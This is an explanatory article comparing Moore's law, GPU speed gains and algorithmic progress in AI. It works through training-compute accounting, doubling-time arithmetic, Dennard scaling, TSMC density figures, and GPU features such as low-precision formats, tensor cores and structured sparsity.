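# Moore's law, GPU performance and algorithmic progress in AI: three trends and how they differ

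## The quantities being compared and how their growth rates combine

People cite Moore's law, GPU performance and algorithmic progress, often together, to explain why artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced so quickly. Moore's law is Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on an economical chip doubles at a regular interval, which he revised to two years in 1975. GPU performance is the amount of arithmetic that a graphics processing unit, a kind of chip, can do per second. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the arithmetic needed to reach a fixed level of AI capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, prefers the term "software progress" because the savings may come from better data as well as better algorithms.

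All three trends compound, so writers express each as a doubling time. These doubling times describe the growth of different quantities, even though they look comparable.

### Chips, operations and training runs

A transistor is a microscopic switch that a voltage turns on or off. Manufacturers print billions of them onto a piece of silicon called a chip and wire them into circuits that store, add and multiply numbers.

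Engineers first designed the GPU to draw images, which requires doing the same simple calculations for many pixels at once. A GPU therefore has thousands of small arithmetic circuits working in parallel, while an ordinary processor has a few complex ones. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and that work can be divided among many circuits in the same way.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, is a speed, and the two are often confused because their names are nearly identical. FLOP counts for the same calculation can also differ by a factor of two, depending on the counting convention. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single instruction, which some software tools count as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute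 of deep learning models* counts it as two, because chip makers usually do so in their specifications.

The number format sets how many bits store each number: 32 in FP32, 16 in FP16, 8 in FP8. Fewer bits mean less exact numbers, but also smaller circuits and less data to move. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 GPU at close to 10^15 FLOP/s in FP16 and notes that FP8 typically doubles the speed. It also recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its format. Under that rule, when a developer switches from FP16 to FP8, the number of FLOP in the job stays the same and the chip appears to have become faster. The gain is therefore counted as hardware progress, even if it took clever software to make the less exact numbers usable.

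A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, a developer feeds the model examples (for a language model, tokens, which are words or pieces of words), measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This process repeats for weeks or months. Training compute is the total FLOP used in the run.

Erben and colleagues show how to count this total without looking at the hardware at all. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find the adjustments takes about four more. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token:

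training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count toward training compute. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. An old GPU would need to do the same number of operations as a new one, but would take longer.

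### Three different ratios

Moore's law, in its usual modern form, concerns transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip. Moore originally counted components per chip, which can also increase when chips get bigger. A denser chip is faster only if its designers use the extra transistors for arithmetic circuits and find a way to keep those circuits supplied with data.

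GPU performance can mean operations per second per chip or per dollar of chip price, which is called price-performance. If a new chip runs twice as fast as an older one but costs twice as much, performance per chip has doubled while price-performance is unchanged.

Algorithmic progress concerns capability per operation, but capability has no natural unit, so nobody can say when this ratio has doubled. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that raising a system's accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than raising it from 89% to 94%. Both gains are five points, but the first cuts the error rate from about one in 20 to one in 10,000, while the second does not even halve it. Hernandez and Brown therefore invert the ratio to get something measurable, fixing a level of performance and counting the FLOP needed to reach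 it. They take this approach from computer science, where a sorting method is judged by the number of steps it takes to sort a list.

### The accounting identity

Training compute is also the product of four things about the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × training time

Peak FLOP/s is the figure on the manufacturer's specification sheet for the number format in use. Epoch AI defines utilisation as the performance a real job achieves divided by this peak. It stays below 100% because memory delivers numbers more slowly than the chip can multiply them, chips wait for each other across a network, and some steps cannot start until earlier ones finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models.

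Training the invented model above takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousand chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 40% utilisation, together deliver 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that rate, the run takes 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of AI models, gives the example of iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's ImageGPT model. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of time on Nvidia's V100 GPU. Epoch AI assumes the FP16 number format, for which the V100 has a peak of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and a utilisation of 0.3. Multiplying these figures together, and by the 86,400 seconds in a day, gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. As is typical, two of the inputs are assumptions. For another model, MedBERT, the developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's special matrix circuits, and Epoch AI estimates that this missing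 information alone could change the result by a factor of four.

Better algorithms don't change this product, but they improve the performance that a given amount of compute achieves. The standard measure of this improvement is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) describes how to calculate it. Researchers train one model with the old method and another with the new method, using the same compute C for each. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would have needed to match the new method's performance. The gain is C′/C. If the old method needs 5 × 10^22 FLOP to match what the new one does with 10^22, the gain is 5.

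*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces this single number with a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. Davidson and colleagues' ratio is f(C′). If f is constant, one number describes the improvement completely. If f changes with scale, a gain of 5 holds only at the scale where it was measured.

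The second half of the identity follows:

effective compute = training compute × compute-equivalent gain

Hernandez and Brown describe a present-day model's effective compute as the compute it would take to reach the same capability by scaling up old models, with more parameters, more data and some tuning but no new ideas. Epoch AI notes that this notion partly breaks down for distillation, the practice of training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can greatly reduce the small model's training compute, but it does not let the developer go beyond what the larger model could already do with the same budget.

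Moore's law affects only one of the five factors, peak FLOP/s per chip, and it is one of several causes of growth in that factor. The number of chips depends on the budget, training time depends on how long the developer is willing to wait, and utilisation depends on engineering.

It is fair to object that denser chips also make each transistor cheaper, so that Moore's law helps developers to buy more chips. But the number of chips equals spending on chips divided by price per chip, which means that

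number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip = spending on chips × price-performance

Moore's law now sits inside price-performance, which is still a single factor.

The identity holds by definition, but its factors need not move independently. Epoch AI observes that memory speed has not kept up with processing speed, so a chip with a higher peak may well run at a lower utilisation. Similarly, Hernandez and Brown note that the number of GPUs a researcher can use at once is limited both by the budget and by the scientific question of how many can usefully share the problem.

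### From doubling times to annual factors

If a quantity doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. Setting t to one gives the annual growth factor:

g = 2^(1/T)

An annual growth factor g corresponds to a doubling time of T = log 2 / log g years. For example, a factor of 3 gives a doubling time of 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months.

| Doubling time | T in years | Annual factor g | Powers of ten per year | Factor over ten years |
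|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2 | 1.41 | 0.15 | 32 |
| 18 months | 1.5 | 1.59 | 0.20 | about 100 |
| 12 months | 1 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 1,024 |
| 8 months | 0.67 | 2.83 | 0.45 | about 33,000 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 4.00 | 0.60 | about 1 million |

The last column shows why small disagreements over a doubling time matter. Shortening the doubling time from 24 months to 18 triples the total growth over a decade.

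If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every year, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) describes this as effective compute doubling every 12 months. The percentage gain in efficiency is larger than the percentage fall in the requirement. If the requirement drops by 30% a year, 70% of it remains, and 1/0.7 is about 1.43, so efficiency rises by about 43%.

### Factors multiply, logarithms add

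Effective compute is the product of its parts, so its annual growth factor is the product of theirs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer uses 1.5 times as many chips as a year earlier, each with 1.4 times the peak speed, and runs them for 1.2 times as long at the same utilisation. Suppose also that better methods bring a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Then training compute grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.2 = 2.52, and effective compute by a factor of 2.52 × 2 = 5.04.

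Logarithms can divide that fivefold rise into shares, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The factors themselves multiply, so the 1.4 for faster chips is not a share of the total 5.04. In base ten, the logarithms are 0.18 for the number of chips, 0.15 for peak speed, 0.08 for time and 0.30 for algorithms, which total 0.70 before rounding. Faster chips therefore account for about 21% of the growth and algorithms for about 43%. Percentages of AI progress attributed to hardware or to algorithms are usually calculated this way.

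Doublings per year can be added, unlike doubling times, because they are base-two logarithms of the annual growth factors. If hardware doubles every 24 months and algorithms every 12, the combined rate is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 doublings a year, or one doubling every eight months. Multiplying the annual growth factors in the table gives the same result, 1.41 × 2.00 = 2.83, which is growth of 183%. Adding the percentages, 41% and 100%, would understate this as 141%.

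### What a doubling time leaves out

"AI compute doubles every nine months" could mean several things. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard gives separate growth rates for the computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter, the performance that a dollar of chip spending buys, and the training compute of leading language models. If buyers spend more, the total computing power sold can grow quickly even when performance per dollar barely changes. The dashboard also reports the growth of an index of model capabilities in points per year, and an index that rises by a steady number of points has no fixed doubling time.

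The denominator must be stated along with the quantity, because FLOP/s per chip, per dollar and per watt are three different series. "Per dollar" can refer to the purchase price of a chip or the cost of renting it, in either current or inflation-adjusted dollars.

Growth rates also depend on what the measurer holds fixed. A series for GPU speed that uses FP16 throughout measures something different from one that uses the fastest format on each new chip. The second series will jump whenever manufacturers introduce a format with fewer bits, even if FP16 speed has not changed. Measuring algorithmic progress involves more choices, because the measurer has to fix a test, a score on that test and an older method to compare against.

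Gundlach and colleagues argue that the measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend entirely on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains with the same method every year and quadruples the compute each time. Suppose also that the method's compute-equivalent gain over reference method A rises with the square root of the compute, while its gain over reference method B is 2 at every scale. The gain over B then stays constant, while the gain over A doubles every 12 months even though the developer has invented nothing and only bought more compute.

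## Moore's law and transistor density

Gordon Moore's original claim was about manufacturing cost. He was directing research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when the magazine *Electronics* asked him for predictions for the next ten years. In his article, *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965), he worked out how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible.

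A chip and its package cost about the same however many components the chip has, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. But a chip with more components is more likely to contain a faulty one, in which case the manufacturer has to throw the chip away. In an invented example, each attempt at a chip costs $10. If the chip has 50 components and 80% of attempts succeed, each working component costs 25 cents. With 100 components and a success rate of 60%, each costs about 17 cents. With 200 components and a success rate of 20%, each costs 25 cents again, so the cheapest design is the one with 100. If the manufacturer then learns to make 60% of the 200-component chips work, their components cost about 8 cents each, and that design becomes the cheapest.

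In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much. The number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for that to change for at least a decade. According to *1965*, a Computer History Museum page on the history of Moore's article, he had only five data points, from 1959 to 1964. He forecast 65,000 components by 1975, which matches sixteen yearly doublings from a single transistor in 1959 (65,536). In a 2005 interview for Intel, Moore said the industry had managed nine doublings over that decade instead of ten.

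### The revision of 1975

In the conference talk *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, split the 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area. Finer lines and spacings fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". Earlier chips had used much of their surface for wiring and for gaps that isolated components from one another, and designers had learned to fill that space with working components.

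On a logarithmic scale, larger chips account for about 27% of the growth, finer lines for 31% and cleverness for 42%. Only the last two affect density, and together they raised it by a factor of 3,200 in 16 years, a doubling every 16 or 17 months. The number of components per chip doubled every 12 months, so count and density have grown at different rates from the beginning.

Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer as before, but he saw little more to gain from cleverness. The densest chip in his data, a type of memory that needed no electrical contacts inside its grid of components, already packed those components almost as tightly as possible. He expected cleverness to contribute at most one more factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone would double the number of components per chip every 21 months, and Moore predicted that growth would slow to a doubling about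 every two years by the end of the decade.

The often-quoted figure of 18 months refers to computer performance, not the number of transistors. In the 2005 interview, Moore said he had never given that figure and attributed it to an Intel colleague, Dave House, who reasoned that if the number of transistors doubled every two years and the transistors also got faster, performance would double every 18 months.

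People now use "Moore's law" to describe trends in at least four quantities: transistors per chip, transistor density, cost per transistor and processor speed. Transistors per chip is the closest to what Moore counted, and GPU makers have raised it partly by making bigger chips. Cost per transistor depends on both density and the cost of processing a wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips. Processor speed depends partly on how fast the transistors switch.

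### Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, making transistors smaller also made them faster. Moore noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit allows it to run faster at the same power per unit area. Robert Dennard's team at IBM turned this into an exact rule. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) sets out the rule for the MOSFET, the kind of transistor that digital chips use. In a MOSFET, the voltage on an electrode called the gate controls whether current flows through the silicon beneath it.

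An engineer applying the rule divides all voltages and dimensions, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate, by a single factor, κ, and multiplies the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon by κ. Since voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and the small transistor behaves like a scaled copy of the large one. Dennard's team tested this with κ = 5, cutting the insulating layer from 100 nanometres to 20. After they rescaled current and voltage by five, the measured curves for the two transistors were very similar.

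A shrink factor of 1.4 is convenient for a worked example because it almost exactly doubles density. The last column of the table shows what happens if the dimensions shrink and the clock speeds up as before but the voltage stays the same.

| Quantity | Factor under the rule | κ = 1.4 | κ = 1.4, voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | κ² | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Voltage | 1/κ | 0.71 | 1 |
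| Capacitance per circuit | 1/κ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Clock speed | κ | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | 1/κ³ | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Power per circuit | 1/κ² | 0.51 | 1 |
| Power per mm² | 1 | 1 | 1.96 |

Capacitance is the charge that a circuit must move per volt when it switches. Each switching event uses energy proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter. Power is that energy multiplied by the number of switching events per second.

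Under the full rule, each square millimetre holds 1.96 times as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often, which gives 2.7 times as much switching for the same power and heat. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink nearly doubles the power per square millimetre. Even without the faster clock, power per square millimetre rises by a factor of 1.4 with each shrink, or more than fivefold over five shrinks.

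### Why voltages stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. A designer who lowers the supply voltage must also lower the threshold, or the transistor switches more slowly. But a transistor below its threshold still leaks a small current, which grows exponentially as the threshold comes down. How steeply it grows depends on temperature and does not change when the transistor is made smaller.

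Dennard and colleagues described this in 1974 as one area in which the transistor's behaviour failed to scale. They considered dividing the absolute temperature by κ as well. For a shrink of 1.4, that would mean cooling a chip from room temperature to about −60 °C, with further cooling at every later shrink. Cooling would also change how easily charge moves through the silicon, which would disrupt the rest of the scaling rule.

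Leakage was too small to matter while thresholds were high. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) shows that manufacturers did not follow Dennard's rule for much of this time. They kept the supply at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, while the smallest features shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. Voltage then fell in step with feature size, at roughly 10 volts per micrometre, until the 130-nanometre generation. At that ratio, the next generation, 90 nanometres, would have used 0.9 volts. Dennard and colleagues reported in 2006 that high-performance chips of that generation used 1 to 1.2 volts, and that leakage had become a significant part of their power.

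Chips were already running hot by then. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that power density rose 30-fold while voltages were coming down, largely because designers raised clock speeds faster than Dennard's rule predicted. They split each calculation into more, shorter steps, which let them double the clock frequency with each generation instead of multiplying it by 1.4. Designers also accepted some leakage deliberately, because the design that uses the least total power for a given speed has a fairly low threshold voltage and loses about 30% as much energy to leakage as it uses for switching.

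### What happened to processor speed

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2004 or 2005. The clearest sign is the slowdown in clock frequency, which rose from 25 MHz in 1985 to 3 GHz in 2002, according to slides by Thompson (2020). At that rate of growth, a processor in 2018 would have run at about 270 GHz, but the one on the slides ran at 4 GHz and had six cores, or complete processors on one chip. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) identifies power as the main obstacle, because a faster clock needs more of it and chips were already using as much as buyers would tolerate.

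For overall speed, the usual measure is SPECint, a set of ordinary programs that run mostly on whole-number arithmetic. The SPEC organisation has replaced the programs several times, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026), a blog analysis, links the versions through computers that have scores on both an old version and its successor. Its growth rates are quite different from Thompson's:

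| Source | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | 1994–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| Thompson | 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Thompson | 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years |
| Thompson | 2015–2018 | 4% | 18 years |
| Shape of Code | SPECint 1995 | 25.9% | 3.0 years |
| Shape of Code | SPECint 2000 | 14.2% | 5.2 years |
| Shape of Code | SPECint 2007 | 13.9% | 5.3 years |
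| Shape of Code | SPECint 2017 | 10.5% | 6.9 years |

Compounded from 1994 to 2018, Thompson's rates make processors about 400 times faster, while Shape of Code's make them only about 40 times faster. The choice of computers may explain part of the gap. *The Decline of Computers* bases its account of the slowdown on the work of John Hennessy and David Patterson. A widely used series by the two takes the highest score in each year, as Hennessy (2019) notes on his chart in *The End of Moore's Law, CPUs (as we know them)*. Shape of Code fits a trend to many desktop machines. That difference alone seems unlikely to produce a tenfold gap, so the methods of linking one benchmark version to the next probably matter too.

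The sources agree that growth fell by more than half, but are less clear about when. Shape of Code dates the slowdown to about 2007 and attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling, but its own table shows most of the fall in results from the 2000 version of the benchmark, which was in use before then.

Manufacturers kept adding transistors after clock speeds stopped rising, and used them for larger on-chip memories and more cores. Extra cores only help if a program can divide its work among them. Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a program's running time on one core goes on steps that must happen in order, 64 cores make it less than nine times faster. The parallel work that GPUs do has far fewer such steps, so GPUs could make better use of the extra transistors. However, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that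 gains in GPU performance have generally come with higher power use and prices.

### Density in 2025 and 2026

TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, publishes density figures for each new manufacturing process. Its 2-nanometre process, N2, went into volume production in the last quarter of 2025. In a 2024 paper, TSMC claimed that N2's chip density was more than 1.15 times that of its 3-nanometre process. The next process with smaller features is A14, scheduled for 2028 with more than 20% higher logic density than N2, according to TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI*. Logic circuits process data rather than store it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* gives target increases of 23% for logic alone and 20% for a chip with a mixture of circuits.

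These gains are small by historical standards. Shrinking features by a factor of 1.4 in each direction doubles density, while a 15% gain requires a factor of only about 1.07. If A14 arrives on schedule and delivers 20% to 23%, density will be on pace to double every seven to twelve years. The figures are TSMC's own, and those for A14 are targets for a process not yet in production.

TSMC plans a process called A16 between N2 and A14. Tom's Hardware describes it as a version of N2 that delivers power from the back of the chip. This frees space on the front for other wiring, so TSMC can claim higher logic density without making the transistors smaller. In Moore's terms, this gain comes from cleverness, the factor he expected to run out in the 1970s.

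On-chip memory has limited gains in transistor density. Processors keep the numbers they are about to use in SRAM, a fast memory that usually takes six transistors to store one bit. TSMC's published size for its densest SRAM cell was 0.021 square micrometres in both its 5-nanometre process and N3E, the main version of its 3-nanometre process, even though N3E can fit more logic into the same area.

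Memory density may still improve somewhat. Fudzilla, a technology news site, says the mixed chip in TSMC's comparisons is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits. If those are shares of the chip's area, density gains of 23% for logic and 20% for the whole chip imply a gain of about 17% for memory and analog circuits combined. The two published figures don't show how much of that gain comes from memory.

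Process names such as "3 nm" and "2 nm" now identify product generations rather than physical lengths, so a buyer has to look up density separately. If every dimension shrank from 3 nanometres to 2, density would rise by a factor of 2.25, but the factor TSMC claims is little more than half as large. Going from 2 nanometres to the 1.4 suggested by the name A14 would double density, but TSMC's target is a factor of about 1.2. N2's densest memory stores about 38 million bits per square millimetre, so each bit, with its share of the surrounding circuits, occupies a square roughly 160 nanometres on a side. The names already no longer matched the transistor's dimensions by 2006, when Dennard and his co-authors gave gate lengths of 50 to 70 nanometres for the 90-nanometre generation.

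Power efficiency has improved faster than speed. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* reports that TSMC expects speed at equal power to rise 1.83 times, or about 6% a year, over the ten years from its 7-nanometre process in 2018 to A14. The company expects power efficiency to rise 4.2 times, or about 15% a year. Under Dennard's rule, shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 every two years would have made them more than five times faster over the same period and cut the energy of each switch by a factor of more than 150.

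### Cost per transistor

The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing a wafer divided by the number of usable transistors on it. When density doubled, a manufacturer could charge 50% more for a wafer and each transistor would still be 25% cheaper. If density rises by 20%, a 20% increase in the wafer price cancels the saving.

*The Decline of Computers* estimates that the cost of building a leading-edge chip factory grew by 11% a year over 25 years, or 13% including the cost of developing the process. Chip sales grew by only 5% a year. Companies could cover the difference for a while by taking over the customers of competitors that dropped out, and the number of manufacturers with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four in 2014–2016. One of those four, GlobalFoundries, then decided not to develop the next process. The article also quotes an industry joke, "Moore's second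 law", that the cost of a factory doubles every four years. That would be 19% a year, well above the article's own estimate.

Hennessy concluded in 2019 that, because of factory costs, improvement in cost per transistor was slowing even faster than growth in transistor numbers. TSMC maintains that costs will continue to fall. In its 2024 annual report, the company says it expects A14 to improve significantly on the 2-nanometre process in cost, but it gives no figure and has an obvious interest in persuading customers to move to the newer process. The case for a slowdown is strong, but these sources do not settle whether the cost of a transistor has stopped falling.

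People sometimes use processor prices as a substitute measure of Moore's law. Thompson reports that performance per dollar rose by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, 29% from 2004 to 2008 and 8% from 2008 to 2013. Over ten years, the first rate would multiply performance per dollar by about 50, and the last would roughly double it. These figures also reflect clock speeds, design improvements and the seller's profit margin, so transistors can keep getting cheaper even when processor performance per dollar stops improving.

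### The dispute over whether Moore's law has ended

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told reporters that Moore's law was dead. He was defending the prices of new graphics cards, and he meant that performance for the same money no longer doubled every year and a half. He was talking about cost and processor speed, and he used the 18-month interval that Moore disowned.

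Within days Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, replied that the law was alive and well. He was counting transistors per package, which he expected to rise from about 100 billion to a trillion by 2030. A tenfold increase in eight years is a doubling every 2.4 years, somewhat slower than Moore's two years. A package can hold several chips side by side or in a stack, so Intel could reach a trillion with much less than a tenfold gain in density.

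In 2019, TSMC's head of marketing, Godfrey Cheng, wrote that Moore's law was about density and was not dead. Density has kept rising since then, but it no longer doubles every two years. The best evidence of this is TSMC's own figures for its N2 and A14 processes. Hennessy's chart of Intel processors showed a tenfold gap in 2019 between Moore's prediction and the actual number of transistors.

Huang's position is easiest to support for general-purpose processors, where growth in performance per dollar had slowed to 8% a year long before he spoke. Gelsinger's position depends on counting transistors per package. That has some precedent, since Moore's original count included the gains from larger chips. But Moore was looking for the number of components that minimized the cost of each, so a trillion transistors in a package would continue his 1965 trend only if that were also the cheapest way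 to make them.

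## Why GPU speed rose faster than transistor density

A chip's peak speed is the product of three factors:

FLOP/s per chip = transistor density × silicon area × FLOP/s per transistor

Moore's law in its modern form concerns only transistor density. Silicon area grows when manufacturers make larger chips or put more than one in a package. FLOP/s per transistor depends on design: what share of the transistors do arithmetic, how much each arithmetic circuit does per clock cycle, and how fast the clock runs.

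Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, compared the company's data-centre GPUs in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk at the 2023 Hot Chips conference. He put the K20X, from 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) and the H100, from 2022, at 4,000 TFLOP/s, about 1,000 times as fast.

For the K20X, the table below uses the transistor count and area of the GK110 chip from NVIDIA's *Inside Pascal* (2016). *Inside Pascal* lists that chip under the K40, a slightly later model, so the calculation assumes that the K20X uses the same chip. The H100's transistor count and area come from TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100*.

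| | K20X | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 7.1 billion | 80 billion | 11.3 |
| Area | 551 mm² | 814 mm² | 1.5 |
| Density, millions per mm² | 12.9 | 98.3 | 7.6 |
| Charted speed, TFLOP/s | 3.94 | 4,000 | 1,015 |
| FLOP/s per transistor | 555 | 50,000 | 90 |

On a logarithmic scale, density accounts for 29% of the gain, area for 6% and FLOP/s per transistor for 65%. Much of the 90-fold rise in FLOP/s per transistor comes from easier operations, because the K20X's speed is for 32-bit numbers, while the H100's is for 8-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications.

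### Many circuits working in parallel

Matrix multiplication suits a chip with thousands of arithmetic circuits. To calculate each number in the result, the chip multiplies the numbers in a row of the first matrix by the corresponding numbers in a column of the second, then adds the products. None of these numbers in the result depends on another, so the chip can compute thousands at once.

The work also reuses its data heavily. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications but only 2n² input numbers, so each input takes part in n multiplications. This reuse saves energy, because fetching a number can take far more energy than using it. For an older 45-nanometre process, Dally gives 640 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for reading a 32-bit number from memory outside the chip, 3.7 for multiplying two such numbers and 0.9 for adding them. At those rates, a number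 from outside must take part in about 140 multiply-and-add steps before the arithmetic uses as much energy as the fetch did, and if n is 1,000, it takes part in 1,000 steps.

An ordinary processor spends most of its energy managing instructions. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a lecture at the National University of Singapore, Dally (2026) gave the example of an ARM processor that uses 250 picojoules on an instruction whose actual work, a 16-bit addition, needs 0.032 picojoules. Dally explained that part of this energy goes to predicting which instruction will come next and discarding the work when the prediction is wrong. GPU cores do not make these predictions, so they are simpler and leave more of the chip for arithmetic.

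Parallel cores let GPUs use extra transistors, but for speed to grow faster than the transistor count, designers also had to change the arithmetic GPUs performed. According to NVIDIA, FP32 speed rose by a factor of 2.1 from the K40 to the P100 of 2016, while the transistor count rose by a factor of 2.2. The P100 had only 24% more FP32 cores, and the rest of the gain came from a 69% faster clock.

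### Shorter number formats

A binary multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. It multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the results, so its size grows with the square of the number of digits. An FP32 number has 24 significant binary digits and an FP16 number has 11. The other bits hold the sign and the exponent, which sets the position of the binary point. An FP32 multiplier therefore forms 576 digit products, and an FP16 multiplier forms 121, about a fifth as many.

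The figures on Dally's slides come close to this. In circuits that design software generated for a 45-nanometre process, an FP32 multiplier occupies 7,700 square micrometres and an FP16 multiplier 1,640, a ratio of 4.7. The energy per multiplication falls by a factor of 3.4 from FP32 to FP16, according to figures Dally takes from his colleague Mark Horowitz. A multiplier for 8-bit whole numbers occupies 282 square micrometres and uses 0.2 picojoules per multiplication, so about 27 of them fit in the space of one FP32 multiplier.

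Rated speeds rise less steeply, usually only doubling each time the number of bits is halved, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note. Multipliers are only part of the chip, and the resources needed to move a number over a wire are proportional to its bits, not to their square. Nvidia's P100 is rated twice as fast in FP16 as in FP32 because each FP32 core can work on two FP16 numbers at once, packed into the space of one FP32 number.

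A 4-bit format has only 16 codes, so engineers must choose carefully which values they represent. Most of a model's weights, the parameters that multiply its inputs, lie close to zero, but a few lie far out. If an engineer spreads the 16 values across the whole range, most of them land where there are few weights. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, addresses this by giving each group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, which raises the storage needed to 4.5 bits per number. Engineers also clip the outliers, treating them as smaller than they are, so that the 16 values can sit closer together where most of the weights lie. In his 2026 lecture, Dally said that clipping makes four bits almost as accurate as six. Making such formats work in training depends as much on algorithms as on hardware.

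### Tensor cores

A chip uses a fixed amount of energy to fetch each instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it applies to. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules for a GPU, against 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic in an FP16 multiply-and-add. With so much overhead, more efficient arithmetic saves little energy overall. Switching from FP32 to FP16 cuts the arithmetic from 4.6 picojoules to 1.5, but cuts the total only from 34.6 to 31.5, or 9%.

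Nvidia reduced the overhead per calculation by making each instruction do more. The tensor core, which it introduced with the V100 in 2017, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of FP16 numbers and adds the result to a third matrix. This takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, with the overhead of only one instruction.

| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic, pJ | Arithmetic plus overhead, pJ | Total per operation, pJ |
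|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-and-add | 2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 15.8 |
| Four multiply-and-adds | 8 | 6 | 36 | 4.5 |
| 4 × 4 matrix multiplication | 128 | 110 | 140 | 1.1 |

The last column, calculated from Dally's figures, falls by a factor of 14. Later tensor cores handle larger matrices, which spreads the overhead further.

The V100 is also the best evidence of how much tensor cores can do without better transistors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* lists 21.1 billion transistors on 815 mm² for the V100 and 15.3 billion on 610 mm² for the P100, so the V100's density was only 3% higher. Both chips have a power rating of 300 watts. Yet the V100's FP16 speed was 125 TFLOP/s, 5.9 times the P100's 21.2. Larger area accounts for a factor of 1.3, and more FLOP/s per transistor accounts for a factor of 4.3. The V100 reaches this speed only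 in matrix multiplication, and other operations run on its ordinary cores.

### Structured sparsity

A developer can often set many of a trained model's weights to zero without losing accuracy. Multiplying by zero is wasted work, but skipping it proved difficult. Matrix circuits are efficient because numbers move through them in a regular order, and zeros in random places disrupt that order. Dally said in 2026 that he had published several papers on methods for exploiting irregular zeros, and that the methods turned out to be bad ideas.

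Structured sparsity, which Nvidia introduced with the A100 in 2020, requires a model's zero weights to follow a pattern. The developer trains the model as usual, then sets at least two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, choosing those closest to zero. A second round of training lets the remaining weights compensate. The chip stores only the remaining weights and their positions, uses the positions to select the matching inputs, and multiplies each weight by its input.

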